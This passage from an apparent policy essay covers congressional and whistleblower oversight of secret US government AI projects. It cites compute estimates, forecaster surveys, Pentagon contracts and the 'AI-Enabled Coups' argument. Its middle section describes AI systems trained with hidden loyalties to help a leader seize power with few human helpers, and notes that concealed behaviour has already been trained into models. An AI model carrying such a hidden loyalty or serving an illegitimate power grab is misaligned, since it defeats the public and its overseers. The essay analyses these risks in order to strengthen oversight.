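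Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 how large such a project could become. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak, and NASA took about 0.8 per cent at the peak of the Apollo program. Those shares would now be $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Epoch AI calculated that three years of spending at the Apollo rate would buy enough chips for a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. Pooling the roughly 27 million H100-equivalents that American companies were expected to buy anyway would allow about 3 × 10²⁹. Its final estimate was a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4.

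The estimate assumes ample money and political support, as well as a supply of chips, which a war over Taiwan could interrupt. It also leaves little time for the smaller experiments that normally precede a large training run. It describes what a project could do if one existed, without predicting that one will.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They assumed that the first system able to speed up AI research tenfold would be built in the United States by 2035. On average, they gave a 34 per cent chance that it would come from a government-led project, meaning one in which the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

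If that happened, they gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project. Multiplying the two probabilities gives only about a 16 per cent chance of a project under military or intelligence control, though people sometimes quote the 46 per cent alone. On the question of who would control the project, the experts' average was 53 per cent and the forecasters' 40, and several participants initially misread the question. Eleven people are too few to support a precise estimate. A simple average of past American technology projects gave 77 per cent, but the organisers had not calculated it in time to show the participants.

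### Whether the power of the purse still binds

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI hardware in the United States, total value in mid-2025 | $99 billion |
| AI hardware purchases in the United States, projected yearly average | $230 billion |
| All US intelligence spending, fiscal 2024 | $106.3 billion |
| Pentagon request for AI, fiscal 2025 | $1.8 billion |
| Each Pentagon contract of July 2025 | Up to $0.2 billion |

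The hardware figures come from Epoch AI. The four Pentagon contracts are worth at most $800 million in total, about a third of 1 per cent of projected private hardware purchases for one year. For that price the department gets tools based on models that investors paid to develop. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply its business chatbot to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. That service was unclassified, but the price shows how little an agency may need to pay for access to an advanced model.

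The size of an appropriation used to give Congress some idea of what the government was acquiring. Albert Engel could not find out what the Army was building in 1945, but he could see that it cost a great deal. A committee cannot tell from the size of a $200 million software contract whether the money pays for a tool that sorts supply records or one that helps choose targets.

The government could also use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them first. Workshop participants gave only a 3 per cent chance that the government would force a company to build the system, partly because companies were already trying to build it. They thought a consortium more likely, at 14 per cent. One participant pointed out that a consortium might need the government to coordinate it but not to fund it. Epoch AI's figures make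 this plausible, because merging the country's AI chips under one organisation would by itself give that organisation four to five times the computing power of the largest existing project.

Congress still has power over classified AI work. Agencies generally may not accept free services to get around a limit on their funds, and the government must pay any company it compels to work. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Classified networks, cleared technicians and the electricity to run the models all cost public money. Most importantly, Congress can forbid agencies to spend any money on a particular use of AI. Such a ban covers the salaries of the officials involved, no matter who paid to develop the model.

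A ban is useful only if legislators know what to forbid and officials obey it. In the 1980s Congress barred American intelligence agencies from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. White House staff then secretly raised money for them from foreign governments, private donors and arms sales to Iran. AI makes it easier to get around legislators' control of spending, because private companies have already paid to develop it.

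Congress therefore needs reports on what the government can do as well as on what it spends. For a contracted model, these reports could identify which agencies use it, for which tasks and under whose orders, and any limits that officials asked the company to remove. The committees could receive the reports in secret. After the elections of November 2026, Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* predicted that the new Democratic majorities would investigate the AI companies. Control of the committees will let those majorities demand the full contracts.

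### The argument that AI reduces the number of insiders

Even a well-informed committee partly depends on people inside a project to tell it when the official account is false. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, explains how AI could remove many of those people. The paper is about seizures of power, but its central argument also applies to secret programs:

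1. Leaders have always needed many people to help them carry out a large illegitimate plan.
2. Those people can refuse to help, resign or warn others, which restrains the leaders.
3. AI systems may become able to do most of their work.
4. Whoever controls the systems could make them obey a particular leader, perhaps through a loyalty hidden in training.
5. A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

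If all five are true, a leader could act with very few human helpers, and few people would be left who knew enough to object.

Leaders have needed helpers, but those helpers have been an unreliable check on them. Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making, and Volkswagen's engineers objected but were overruled. AI would weaken this check further. Still, insiders helped expose about half of the secrets compared earlier, so losing them would matter.

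Grimes's exposure model gives a rough idea of how much having fewer insiders lowers the chance that a secret gets out. He estimated from the FBI scandal that each insider has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of exposing a secret each year. At that rate, the chance of exposure within five years is about 71 per cent with 1,000 insiders and about 12 per cent with 100. At his lowest estimated rate, it is 2 per cent with 1,000 insiders and 0.2 per cent with 100. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody knows the right rate for an AI project.

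A headcount may also understate the loss. AI would probably replace researchers and analysts before it replaced electricians and guards. The remaining staff could report that a guarded data centre existed, but fewer of them would know what its models were doing.

Nobody could hide a training site of the size Epoch AI describes, which would use more electricity than New York City does on average. But a finished model could run unnoticed in a commercial data centre, so computing needs are a better safeguard against secret training than against secret use.

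There is some early evidence on obedience. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The ordinary explanation is that a model that won't discuss explosives with the public would be of little use to a bomb disposal officer if it refused him too. But a model trained to refuse as little as possible may not refuse an unlawful order, as a human analyst can. Hidden loyalties are more speculative. Researchers have trained concealed behaviour into models, but nobody is known to have put a secret loyalty into one that a government uses.

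The Pentagon has several AI suppliers, which is evidence against the idea that a few people will control everything, but also makes it easier to replace a supplier that objects. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, Anthropic's Claude was among the few models available for classified work until the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on its use. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September officials were close to moving all their classified AI work to other suppliers. The public learned a good deal from the dispute, but the military could still get AI elsewhere.

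Employees have less leverage than a company. In April 2026 hundreds of Google workers asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, warning that its secrecy meant their technology might do harm without their knowledge. They could object to the contract because it was public, but would have no chance to object to a particular use inside a classified network. That week Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose".

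### Secrecy and ways to dissent

Some secrecy about advanced AI is easy to justify. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, benefits from an enormous investment for almost nothing. The 2024 memorandum warned that foreign governments would use insiders and cyber espionage to steal American AI research. Publishing a data centre's layout could help a saboteur, and announcing a national project might provoke rivals to start their own.

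These reasons for secrecy apply to weights, methods and security arrangements, but they do not justify hiding a project's existence and purpose from cleared legislators. Secrecy also keeps out critics who might catch mistakes, as the Navy found with the A-12. With AI, the larger danger is that leaders could use a capability that nobody outside their circle knows they have.

Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single central project unless other risks make it necessary. They want any such project to have safeguards against a coup built into its design. They also want independent overseers to know what the models can do, which instructions they follow and how the project uses its computing power, and they want legislatures to hire enough technical staff to understand this information. They recommend that the models refuse to help anyone seize power and that auditors check them for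 hidden loyalties.

A central project would also need a way for employees to report wrongdoing to someone its director does not control. American intelligence employees formally have one already. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency must send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The director of national intelligence has this duty for complaints made to the inspector general who covers all the intelligence agencies. In 2019 an acting director initially withheld a complaint about the president that this inspector general had found credible.

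Clayton now holds that post while leading the Super Intelligence Force, so he might have to forward a complaint about AI work that he helped to coordinate. Congress could avoid this conflict by letting the inspector general send AI complaints straight to the committees. Employees who think a lawful project is unwise have no wrongdoing to report, so they need a separate way to raise policy disagreements. The State Department has had a dissent channel for this purpose since 1971, and a central AI project could set up a similar one, with copies of serious dissents going to cleared legislators. Employees can report only what they know, so a project run mostly by AI would also have to give auditors the models' instructions and records of their work.
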